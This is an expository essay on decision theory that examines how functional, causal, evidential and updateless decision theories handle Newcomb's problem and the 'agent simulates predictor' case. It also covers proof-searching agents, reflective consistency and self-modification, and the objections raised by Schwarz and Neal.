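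The expression in quotation marks, which Yudkowsky and Soares underline instead, names a variable in P that stands for the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. The agent can name this output before knowing what it is, so the self-reference does no harm. The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything the arrows lead to, and leaves all other variables alone.

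The corresponding formula for causal decision theory sets the agent's physical act instead of the output of its function. It also updates the agent's beliefs on x, whereas FDT uses x only to pick which output to set.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant, so x is empty. G has arrows from the function's output to the agent's act and to the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting the output to one-boxing makes the box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to two-boxing makes it 1% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Conditioning on the act gives the same values, but it also preserves correlations between the act and the world that don't follow from the arrows, which FDT leaves out.

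An intelligent agent can foresee that it will take one box, so it is already 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that it should then take both. They answer that when the agent evaluates two-boxing, it supposes that its decision function outputs two-boxing, and in that hypothetical the prediction changes too. Its earlier confidence that the box was full doesn't affect this calculation.

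This is the closest their paper comes to ASP, because none of its examples has a predictor whose output the agent can compute. The answer would still work if the agent were certain of the prediction, as long as the graph had an arrow from the agent's function to the prediction.

### What makes a prediction depend on the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind these arrows subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her writing depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in either sense, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

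On this view, Newcomb's predictor depends on the agent's function because the predictor contains an accurate model of the agent. A gene that merely correlates with a choice contains no such model. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but does not remove it.

Ideally, FDT would have an operator for working out what else would be different if any given logical statement were true. Nobody knows how to define one, so Yudkowsky and Soares require the graph as an input. Causal decision theory also needs a graph, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. FDT has no comparable method for finding subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as perhaps its largest open problem.

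Soares and Fallenstein give a simple case in which finding exact copies of the agent's algorithm is not enough. An opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, so the graph needs one arrow to the opponent's move from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. They also ask how to treat someone who decides using an imperfect model of the agent, but give no general rule. The predictor in ASP differs from both, because it proves something about the agent without running or copying it.

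### How the agent's proofs affect the graph

In LaVictoire's success case, the agent proves that Ω() = 1 if A() = 1, and that Ω() = 2 if A() = 2, but it can't find a proof of either prediction without assuming what A() returns. An arrow from A() to Ω() would represent this information, so the agent can use its proofs to supply the missing arrow. With that arrow, FDT takes one box, as the proof-based agent does.

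In the failure case, the agent proves that Ω() = 2 by writing out the predictor's run. It can then prove both "A() = 1 implies Ω() = 2" and "A() = 2 implies Ω() = 2". Neither proof uses its premise about A(), whereas the proofs in the success case do. An agent that drew its graph from these proofs would treat the prediction as a constant and draw no arrow from A() to Ω(). FDT would then take both boxes, since it would expect $1,000 from both and $0 from one.

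In the failure case, an outside observer could still argue for the arrow, because the predictor reasoned correctly about the agent's code and its output matches the agent's. Yudkowsky and Soares justify the arrow by saying that the predictor is good at reasoning about FDT, and this predictor fits that informal description well. Their description therefore suggests a graph with the arrow, while the agent's own proofs suggest one without it.

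Suppose an agent following FDT has its graph written into its program and faces the predictor from the failure case. We assume the predictor can prove what the formula returns for that graph.

| | Graph with an arrow to Ω() | Graph without one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of one box | $1,000,000 | Whatever the box holds |
| Expected value of both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 more than the box holds |
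| Choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Prediction | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Neither agent finds out that its graph is wrong. The first can compute the prediction, see that it is 1, and still leave the $1,000. The second sees that the prediction is 2 and takes both boxes. The graphs differ only in what they imply the prediction would have been if the agent had chosen differently, which no run of either program shows.

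FDT is supposed to derive the best choice from the graph, so a supporter can't justify the first graph by saying that an agent using it wins the million. To justify the arrow without appealing to the payoff, FDT needs a rule for supposing something that the agent can already refute.

It is hard to say what that rule would be. The agent has a record of the predictor's run, in which every step follows from the last and the final output is 2. If the prediction were 1, some step would have to be different. When Ω() is a single variable, the "do" operator avoids the question of which step by overwriting the variable's value. If the graph also has a variable for each step, someone has to decide which step the arrow should lead to. Supposing a different result still contradicts arithmetic even at the natural candidate, the step where the predictor finds its proof that the agent two-boxes, because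 calculation determines whether a string of symbols is a valid proof.

Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm returned a different output from the one it actually returns, and how this would affect other algorithms. They are unsure whether these questions have meaningful answers. Demski and Garrabrant also consider it an open problem how an agent should reason about taking one action when it can prove that it will take another.

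### Seeing the money and deducing it

FDT has a clearer answer when the agent sees the prediction's result. In a version that Drescher described in 2006, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking it, as they do in Gibbard and Harper's version, where people open the opaque box before choosing.

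The agent's observation is now either "full" or "empty", and P has a separate variable for the function's output in each case. An agent that sees a full box sets the output for "full". Let q be the probability that it would take both boxes if it saw that the million was missing. With the 99% predictor, Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation comes to

- one-boxing when full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q
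- two-boxing when full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

One-boxing is better for every q. If the agent would certainly take both boxes on finding the million missing, q is 1, and one-boxing is worth $990,010 while two-boxing is worth $11,000.

These sums include cases where the agent sees an empty box, even though the agent is looking at a full one. If it considered only the cases where the box is full, taking one box would be worth $1,000,000 and taking both would be worth $1,001,000, so it would take both. Yudkowsky and Soares's notation for this example includes the observation of a full box beside the "do" operator, but their sums do not condition on it.

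They defend this result partly by appealing to the value of information. An evidential decision theorist facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the boxes leads her to take both, and the predictor knows this. They claim that agents following FDT never expect to lose by learning something, because such agents act as they would have committed to acting beforehand.

In ASP the agent deduces that the box is full by simulating the predictor. FDT treats this differently from seeing the full box, because its formula has an input, x, for observations but none for deductions. The agent hasn't seen inside the box, so x is still empty. P has only one variable for the agent's output, and the simulation is part of the calculation that this variable represents. FDT therefore can't set what the agent does after deducing that the box is full, the way it can set what the agent does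 after seeing this.

If the graph has no arrow to Ω(), the agent loses because it can work out the prediction, so the claim about information doesn't automatically cover information the agent gets by thinking.

### Ignoring observations without ignoring deductions

An agent is updateful if it evaluates its options using everything it has learned, and updateless if it evaluates them from its prior, as in UDT. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation, covers whether FDT is updateless, among other questions.

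Abram Demski said there that FDT may or may not be updateless, and that its updateful version is basically Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory. Rob Bensinger, another participant, thought the FDT paper was meant to cover only updateless theories, while leaving open whether an agent should use counterfactuals or conditional probabilities. Scott Garrabrant distinguished three questions that people tend to conflate when they use the name, namely whether the agent identifies with its algorithm or its physical body, whether it reasons causally or evidentially, and whether it updates. He thought the paper was mainly about the first.

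A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows the effect of updating. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating what he believes, and he is good at reasoning about Alice.

Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so an updateful agent would show it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 each time and she loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore keeps a low card hidden, although showing it would save her 25 cents this time.

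The game separates updating from the question of whether the agent chooses single actions or whole policies. Demski notes that the transparent-box problem confuses people who think only about actions, because Omega responds to the agent's policy for what to do when it sees a full box. An updateful agent might recognize that the box's contents depend on its policy and leave the $1,000 behind. But Alice's policy has no effect on which card she receives, so an updateful Alice treats the low card as settled. Yudkowsky and Soares say in two notes that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, but their paper uses actions because they think the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems.

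Neither choosing policies nor ignoring observations is enough to handle ASP. The updateless Alice can ignore her card because her prior gives each card a probability of 1/2. To ignore the prediction in the same way, the agent would need a prior that gives more than one output of Ω() a positive probability. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ordinary probability distribution gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Once the agent's prior includes the predictor's code, it gives "Ω() = 2" a probability of 1, so going back to that prior doesn't let the agent ignore the prediction.

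A suitable theory would have to be updateless about logic too. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the open problems of decision theory, because UDT assumes a prior that already covers every possibility, which an agent that is still working things out doesn't have. In the exchange, Demski asks how much information an updateless agent should set aside, and whether realistic agents have a prior or just a series of partly coherent beliefs. Choosing a policy early in the calculation is one attempt to get around this problem.

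Replacing the graph with conditional probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. According to Soares, quoted by Bensinger, Dai hopes for a theory that conditions on logical facts the agent is still uncertain about. Such an agent could treat its choice as evidence about the prediction, but only until it works the prediction out. Demski describes a similar limit for an evidential agent that learns how reliable Omega is. This agent one-boxes if Omega knows the agent's action better than the agent does. Otherwise it takes both boxes, because its own knowledge of what it will do makes the correlation with the prediction irrelevant.

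### Schwarz's objection to impossible suppositions

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the theory requires an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, namely that a function returns something other than what it returns, and doesn't explain how to do so. He knows of no good model for such suppositions.

Mathematicians suppose falsehoods when they argue by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. But every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT worked like this, an agent that in fact takes one box could conclude anything about what would happen if its function recommended two-boxing, including that the opaque box would be empty and that it would be full.

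The proof-based agents that lose money by acting on spurious proofs show that this worry is more than a philosopher's scruple.

If FDT blocks these inferences, the agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts them. Its beliefs then violate the laws of probability, which require it to be certain of whatever follows from things it is certain of. Schwarz points out that this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to share the mathematical foundations of causal decision theory, since the theorem they rely on assumes that the agent's probabilities obey these laws.

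Schwarz also asks whether, when we suppose that FDT gives a different output in one problem, we may assume that its outputs in all other problems stay the same. In ASP, the same question arises about the predictor's run. We would have to change the prediction without changing the ordinary arithmetic that the agent needs to count its money.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback relative to causal decision theory is its lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning from impossible suppositions. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, because people manage such reasoning well enough in practice. For example, mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. And an agent only needs to know how this predictor's output would change, which doesn't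 require a general theory of impossible suppositions.

The twin prime example fits the success case, where the agent has not worked out the prediction and so can consider both possibilities. It is less useful for the failure case, where the agent has already computed Ω(), because nobody has proved or refuted the twin prime conjecture. Yudkowsky and Soares do want to allow suppositions already known to be false, since they also mention elliptic curves having different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. But they give no rule for deciding which properties would change.

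Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. This avoids the impossible supposition, because such agents are possible, even if they do not follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They objected that the predictor examined the actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently. Schwarz's supposition can avoid this problem if it also covers the past, so that the predictor examined a different agent from the start.

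In ASP, however, the agent would then have to specify which different agent the predictor examined. "The kind of agent who takes one box" includes both the program "return 1", which wins the million, and one-boxers who may get nothing because the predictor cannot follow their calculations. Schwarz's proposal gives an answer only if we also assume that the predictor can foresee the agent's choice. He does not use it to defend one-boxing, since he thinks a person facing transparent boxes should take both.

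One reader replied to Schwarz that, if predictors are infallible, the cases where a causal decision theorist does better than FDT are logically impossible. For example, a causal decision theorist would never see a full transparent box. Schwarz answered that he had meant extremely reliable but fallible predictors. The reader's point applies to the formal versions of ASP, where a sound predictor never fills the box for an agent that takes both boxes. But it does not supply the missing rule, because the losing agent must still evaluate taking one box, which it also never does.

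### Predictors that sort people into categories

The statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a Newcomb predictor could be usefully accurate today by sorting people into categories and checking what others in each category chose. He thinks people facing such a predictor should take both boxes.

Neal takes an example from a 2019 article by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes, and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that the contestant could have worked this out beforehand, because she knew what Cassandra had asked and which choice philosophy students favour. He therefore treats the case as essentially the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent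 boxes.

He then changes the story so that the contestant has just left military intelligence and hasn't heard her fellow students' opinions. If she thinks she is a typical philosophy student, she may be able to infer from her own choice what the others would choose, and so what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, she may learn little about her own case from Cassandra's record with philosophy students.

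FDT's usual argument for one-boxing relies on the predictor having a model of the agent, so prediction by category is a problem for it. Cassandra has only a record of what other people did. By Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction, she therefore resembles the gene more than the predictor. Without an arrow from the contestant's decision function to the prediction, FDT would recommend taking both boxes. A defender of FDT can accept this result, but then FDT does not recommend taking one box with every predictor that has a good record.

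A supporter of FDT could reply that the dependence runs through the other students. If they reason like the contestant, a different output from their shared decision function would have changed the record that Cassandra relied on. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski said that most people who have thought about the subject accept that an agent controls the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble it. Nick Beckstead asked how to measure this resemblance, for example when deciding how many other votes go along with one's own. Demski suggested asking how strongly the decisions correlate, perhaps after forgetting some of what one knows. He added that this might underestimate the effect for reasons related to ASP, but did not explain them. The reply is therefore plausible for a typical student, but it gives no exact way to measure how much the former intelligence officer's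 choice counts.

Like Cassandra, the predictor in Drescher's version of ASP can reach a conclusion about a whole class of agents, namely that any agent able to simulate it will take both boxes. But it infers this from how such an agent decides, not from a count of what others have done. If the agent's program instead provably left the $1,000 behind, the same kind of reasoning would lead to the opposite prediction. The case for drawing an arrow under FDT is therefore stronger than it is with Cassandra, although the agent's own proofs still don't supply one.

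Neal also argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a participant's thoughts. A participant could then be the simulation without knowing it, in which case taking one box would cause the predictor to fill that box. Even causal decision theory would therefore recommend taking one box. But Neal's participants are human beings, and when the participant is a program, a predictor can use a short proof to predict its choice perfectly without running it. The predictor in ASP does this, so the agent cannot suppose that it might be a simulation inside the predictor.

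ASP also fails Neal's requirements for a genuine Newcomb problem. He requires that, for each choice, nothing a participant knows changes her estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct. Once the losing agent has computed that Ω() = 2, it knows the prediction is correct if it takes both boxes and wrong if it takes one. By his standard, it is in the same position as the philosophy student who worked out that her box was empty, and it should take the $1,000.

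## Would the agent choose to keep its own decision procedure?

Even if the losing agent is right to take the $1,000, we can ask whether it would rather have been a different program. Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it would, by that procedure's own standards, wish for a different one. An agent that can rewrite its code would then switch. A person who regrets, before the boxes arrive, that she isn't a one-boxer is also reflectively inconsistent, even if she does nothing about it.

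Dynamic consistency is the narrower property of sticking to one's earlier plans. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose a game has a 34% chance of reaching a second stage, where a switch determines whether the player gets the sure $2,400 or the 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before the first stage, someone with both preferences would pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game reached the second stage, she would pay another penny to set it back to the sure $2,400. She is also reflectively inconsistent, because she would like her later self to choose differently.

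Causal decision theorists deny that Newcomb's problem reveals this kind of reversal, because the causal agent always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and binds itself beforehand only to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky answers that the timing of the decision shouldn't matter, because people who decide to take one box at the last minute get as much as people who decide early. Either way, the causal agent wants a different decision procedure, which is enough to make it reflectively inconsistent.

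Evidential decision theory has a similar defect in a problem that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Each participant in a trial is randomly given one of two sodas to drink. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with $1 million, while the other creates a desire for vanilla and comes with nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, an evidential agent picks chocolate because that choice is evidence that it will get the $1 million. But before drinking, it would commit to vanilla, since a choice made that early is no evidence about which soda it will drink.

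### What a causal agent would turn itself into

A causal agent that can commit to taking one box before the prediction will do so, for example by adding an exception for Newcomb's problem to its own program. If Omega has not yet examined the program, this change raises the agent's payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000, so the agent would pay up to $999,000 to make it.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that binding oneself in this way is right, but denies that it makes one-boxing a rational decision, because a bound agent later carries out its plan without deciding anything. Yudkowsky grants that an agent could refuse the rewrite because it values its way of thinking above any sum of money, but he regards such an agent as consistent only in a trivial sense.

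Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent using causal decision theory would only partly repair its own decision procedure. In their example, the agent will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, for $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. The agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, and a change that makes it cooperate will then carry over to both players and raise each one's payoff from $1 to $2. Each copy can also rewrite itself afterwards, but it treats the other's decision as causally independent of its own and expects to lose $1 by cooperating, so neither copy changes, even though they are identical and both would have changed if either had.

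The program that a causal agent would write to replace itself is nicknamed "Son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this successor treats the moment of its creation as a cutoff. It takes one box if Omega examined the successor itself, but both boxes if Omega examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would write. Any programs the successor writes keep the same cutoff.

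A predictor may get its information before the agent has any chance to rewrite its decision procedure. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. In that case, causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at any time after the birth, even long before the game.

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem shows how this could cost an agent money. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If it is the kind of agent that takes this chance, he can deduce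 that from the original code and will not release the virus.

The causal agent declines the rewrite. It thinks the researcher's prediction about the original code does not depend on what it does now, so the rewrite seems only to remove its option of paying $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. If it is sure the researcher will predict that it pays, it would pay $49 million to prevent the change.

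### What the proof-searching agents would choose

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives each agent a fixed program and does not address whether the agent would prefer a different one. LaVictoire's two cases are enough to derive an answer, although he does not derive it himself.

Suppose that before the game, the agent chooses which program will face Omega, and Omega examines that program. Ω(B) is Omega's prediction about a program B. The agent can choose either its own program A or the one-line program R, which is "return 1".

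In the success case, Omega reasons in PA with no limit on proof length. It predicts one-boxing only if PA proves that the program one-boxes, and because PA is sound, the program then does so. No program can therefore earn $1,001,000, which would require taking both boxes after Omega had predicted one-boxing. The most any program can get is $1,000,000, and A already gets that, so it would gain nothing by changing its decision procedure.

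The agent has a short proof that R earns the million, but it cannot prove within its limit that it takes one box itself, so it is harder for it to verify that it already does as well as R. If it accepted only what it could prove within its limit, it might pick R because R is easier to check. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related obstacle, named after Löb, to trusting a reasoner more powerful than oneself. The agent would lose no money by switching to R in this game, but R always returns 1 and would be a poor replacement in most other problems.

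In the failure case, Omega reasons in ZFC with a limit of N symbols, and the agent reasons in PA with a limit large enough to write out Omega's run on either program. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Omega examines R and finds a short proof that it returns 1. PA can confirm this by writing out the run, which also shows that Omega did not find a proof of two-boxing first. PA therefore proves that naming R earns $1,000,000.
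2. Omega examines A and returns 2. PA can confirm this in the same way, so it proves that the opaque box will be empty and that naming A earns at most $1,000.
3. Neither program earns $1,001,000. Since PA is sound, the agent finds no proof that naming either one would earn that much.
4. The agent next looks for a proof of $1,000,000, finds the one about R, and names R.

If asked beforehand which program should play, this agent would choose to replace itself and would pay up to $999,000 to do so. It is therefore reflectively inconsistent, because it would use its own decision procedure to choose a different one.

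The same method makes the agent take both boxes later. While it is choosing a program, its choice determines whether Ω(R) or Ω(A) matters, but once A is in front of the boxes, only Ω(A) matters.

### When the prediction already includes the rewriting

Now suppose Omega predicts the agent's final choice by examining its original program, including its option to rewrite itself. The agent will take one box if it rewrites itself and both boxes if it keeps its old procedure, as in the failure case.

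A program that can rewrite itself is still a single program, so there is only one prediction to calculate. The agent calculates it before deciding whether to rewrite:

- If the prediction is one-boxing, rewriting yields $1,000,000 and keeping the old procedure yields $1,001,000.
- If the prediction is two-boxing, rewriting yields nothing and keeping the old procedure yields $1,000.

The agent keeps its procedure in either case. Omega can prove this with the short argument from the failure case, replacing one-boxing with "rewrite" and two-boxing with "keep". Omega then returns 2, and the agent finds that the box is empty and that rewriting would gain it nothing and lose it $1,000.

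| Program Omega examines | What the agent can prove | What it does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the agent has named | Naming R fills the box | Replaces itself | $1,000,000 |
| The original, with its option to rewrite | The box is empty | Keeps its procedure | $1,000 |

Whether the agent would keep its decision procedure depends on when it considers the question, but the relevant order is not clock time. Suppose Omega copies the agent's original program in the morning, the agent can rewrite itself at noon, and Omega uses the morning copy to make its prediction at one o'clock. At noon, Omega has not yet made the prediction, but the agent can already calculate it because it knows Omega's program and has the same copy. The agent finds that the box will be empty and does not rewrite itself.

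In the success case, the agent instead chooses before its own reasoning has reached the prediction, and it gets the million even if Omega filled the box years earlier. So if its choice doesn't affect which program Omega examines, the proof-searching agent needs to choose before it has worked out the prediction. A causal agent would also decline to rewrite its decision procedure at noon, but it would do so because a change at noon cannot affect a copy from the morning. It would decline even if it had no idea what Omega was going to predict.

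An agent that settled on one-boxing before calculating the prediction could still win with the morning's copy. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes deciding this way, from an early state of ignorance.

### Could the agent be the predictor's simulation?

A causal agent might not need to rewrite itself if, as Neal suggested, it could be a simulation that Omega runs. It must then weigh the $1 million that one-boxing gains if it is the simulation against the $1,000 that one-boxing loses if it is the real agent.

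Cooper and colleagues calculate that if the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. Even a one-in-a-thousand probability of being simulated would be just enough to favor one-boxing, since the expected gain would be $1,000 and the expected loss $999. The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets.

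The argument extends to a predictor that is right 75% of the time. In one such case, Omega tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Philosophers disagree about how likely the agent should think it is to be the simulation. On one view, heads and tails are still equally likely, and on tails the agent is equally likely to be either of two copies, so the probability is 1/4. Another view gives equal weight to the one copy on heads and the two on tails, so the probability is 1/3. A causal agent takes one box on either view, because its expected gain from doing so is $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

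Cooper and colleagues then ask whether this works when nobody runs a simulation. They suggest that an agent might identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, including a prediction in Omega's mind. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and her chance of staying silent is a complicated function of Dorothea's chance of doing so. For one such function, Dorothea can treat each of Theodora's decisions as if it came from running three simulations of Dorothea and copying the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea.

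They show that a causal agent with suitable beliefs about which copy it is can follow the policy that would have looked best beforehand. Their exact method requires the other party's behaviour to be a differentiable function of the agent's policy, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere. If the function is only continuous, a series of simulation models can come arbitrarily close. For some functions with sudden jumps, no reasonable beliefs about which copy the agent is make causal decision theory always compatible with the best policy.

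None of this helps the losing agent in ASP, because Omega never runs it. The agent can even rule out that it is being run inside Omega's calculation. It has finished computing Ω(), and if Ω() included a run of the agent computing Ω(), it would contain a complete run of itself plus extra steps, which is impossible for a computation that finishes.

The agent could still try to identify with the prediction on the grounds that its choice will match it. But Cooper and colleagues take as given how the prediction depends on the agent's policy, and functional decision theory lacks the same information for its graph. The predictions of some proof-searching predictors also depend discontinuously on the policy. A predictor that fills the box only if it can prove that the agent one-boxes would leave it empty for an agent that one-boxes with 99.9% probability, and fill it for one that provably always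 one-boxes.

### Should a causal agent want to become a one-boxer?

Wanting a different decision procedure does not always mean that the agent's current one is faulty. An agent facing the predictor that pays only those who choose alphabetically would want to become one of them, but this doesn't make choosing alphabetically more rational. Yudkowsky therefore treats reflective inconsistency as a fault only when the problem is fair and the agent does systematically worse than others and can foresee this. The agent that loses in ASP does foresee its loss, so the remaining dispute is whether ASP is fair.

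Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, so far as they know. Their example is an agent that receives a blackmail letter from a perfect predictor, who sends them only to people who will pay. The agent does not wish it could switch to CDT and pay, because it reasons that agents disposed to switch get more letters. Whether the claim holds in ASP depends on FDT's graph. If the graph has no arrow from the agent's function to the prediction, an agent following FDT would replace itself for the same reason as the proof-based agent. If the graph has the arrow, the agent already gets the million and has no reason to change.

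If an agent doesn't yet know what problems it will face, whether it should become a one-boxer depends on which problems are more likely. Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but someone who would one-box in the original problem gets $1,000, while a two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Becoming a one-boxer gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so it raises the agent's expected winnings only if the original is at least slightly more likely. Schwarz thinks we have no idea which is more likely.

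A reader replied that people constantly trust those they expect to honour that trust, while demons who reward two-boxers are rare. That seems true of ordinary life, and it favours becoming trustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so everyday cases of trust may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. His objection is weaker in ASP, where the agent knows which predictor it will face before it names a program.

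Participants in the LessWrong discussions have also raised the worry that a causal agent may do better by not becoming a UDT agent. Suppose 999 UDT agents and one CDT agent are randomly paired to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs Drescher's group discussed. Everyone knows that one player follows CDT, but nobody can tell which. If the UDT agents all cooperate, each can expect about $2, since it will probably meet another UDT agent. If they all defect, each gets $1. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent defects and gets $3, which is $1 more per game than it would get as a UDT agent.

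This result depends on the other players being unable to read the agent's program. If they could, they would defect against the agent, and it would get $1. Omega does read the program, so a causal agent wants to change its decision procedure before meeting Omega but not before joining this group.

A UDT agent in the group also wouldn't want to switch to CDT if all 999 had the same opportunity, because it would reason that the others would switch too and everyone would end up with $1. Both procedures are reflectively consistent in this group, even though one earns more than the other, so we can't use this test to determine which is the better way to decide.

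## Can the agent win by deciding before it has worked out the prediction?

The losing agent in ASP keeps searching until its proofs include the predictor's whole run, and by then it treats the prediction as settled. If it stopped sooner, it might still prove what the predictor will do given each choice, and act on that. In an early discussion, one reader proposed that proofs could use their own length as a premise. The agent could then prove that relying on too long a proof gets it at most $1,000, and rely instead on a shorter one that yields the million. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory that did this automatically, but that his formal version didn't.

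Later proposals try to supply such a theory. They differ mainly in what makes the agent stop thinking, and in how they let it stop early in ASP but not in problems where more thought would help.

### Threatening to take both boxes

A familiar way to defeat a supposedly universal predictor is to run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. Vladimir Nesov (2012) calls this a diagonal step in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, and shows that an agent can also apply it to its own reasoning. The agent searches for proofs for a fixed number of steps, and if it proves anything about which action it will take, it does something that contradicts what it proved. If its formal system is sound, it never finds such a proof, because its action would make the proven statement false. The diagonal step therefore never changes the agent's choice, but it guarantees that the agent cannot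 prove what it will do within that number of steps.

Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle can apply this check to every proof. An agent without an oracle has to know how long the proofs covered by the check must be. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the genuine proofs about the two payoffs use only the code of U(), so their length, L, does not depend on how the agent works. If there were a spurious proof no longer than L that one-boxing pays nothing, the agent could combine it with the genuine proof of what one-boxing pays and show, in little more than 2L symbols, that it does not take one box. A diagonal step that covers proofs of that length would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no such spurious proof.

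One reader objected that the length of the protected search is part of the agent's program, so extending the search might also lengthen the proofs it has to cover. Nesov accepted this was possible. The method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the search is extended.

Nesov applies the diagonal step to the predictor's output in ASP. He assumes that the predictor looks only for proofs of one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it finds none. The agent follows an extra rule that it takes both boxes if it proves within its first M steps that Ω() = 1.

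The agent never has to carry out this threat. If it did, it would take both boxes even though the predictor had proved that it would take one, which is impossible if the predictor's proof system is sound. So the agent cannot prove Ω() = 1 within M steps. It may still be able to prove "A() = 1 implies Ω() = 1", and if it finds this proof early, it can take one box and stop. Nesov wants the prediction to be predictable only given the agent's choice.

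Slepnev asked whether the predictor would expect an agent with this rule to take both boxes. Dai added that if the predictor returns 1, a record of its run is a proof of this, and an agent that checks all proofs up to the relevant length must find that proof. Nesov answered that the agent doesn't search that far, because M is tiny compared with the number of steps the agent could take. The agent decides before it could simulate the predictor, so a weak predictor might be able to follow the whole decision.

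Nesov left open the problem of proving that the agent and the predictor both one-box. The predictor's part looks manageable, because if the agent's run is short enough, the predictor can write it out and so prove that the agent takes one box. The agent's part is harder because "A() = 1 implies Ω() = 1" holds if the agent takes one box quickly, but can fail if it first does a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, so the agent has to prove something about its own running time.

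Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. A human reader can see that the predictor's output matters in ASP, but the agent has only the code of U(). Nesov said he had not proposed a complete decision algorithm. He suggested that an agent might protect all sorts of facts, as long as they remain predictable given its choice, and that this could even be what it means to gain control over an event. He did not know whether an agent could protect so many facts and still prove the conditionals it needs.

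### Choosing how long to think

In the limited predictor problem, a simpler relative of ASP, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps. If the program has not finished by then, the predictor assumes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that takes only the opaque box gets the million if it decides within N steps and nothing if it takes longer.

An agent with a halting oracle can win if the predictor can also run the agent's oracle calls. The oracle answers in a single step, so the agent's run is short, and the agent can prove this. It then proves that the predictor will be right about it and takes one box.

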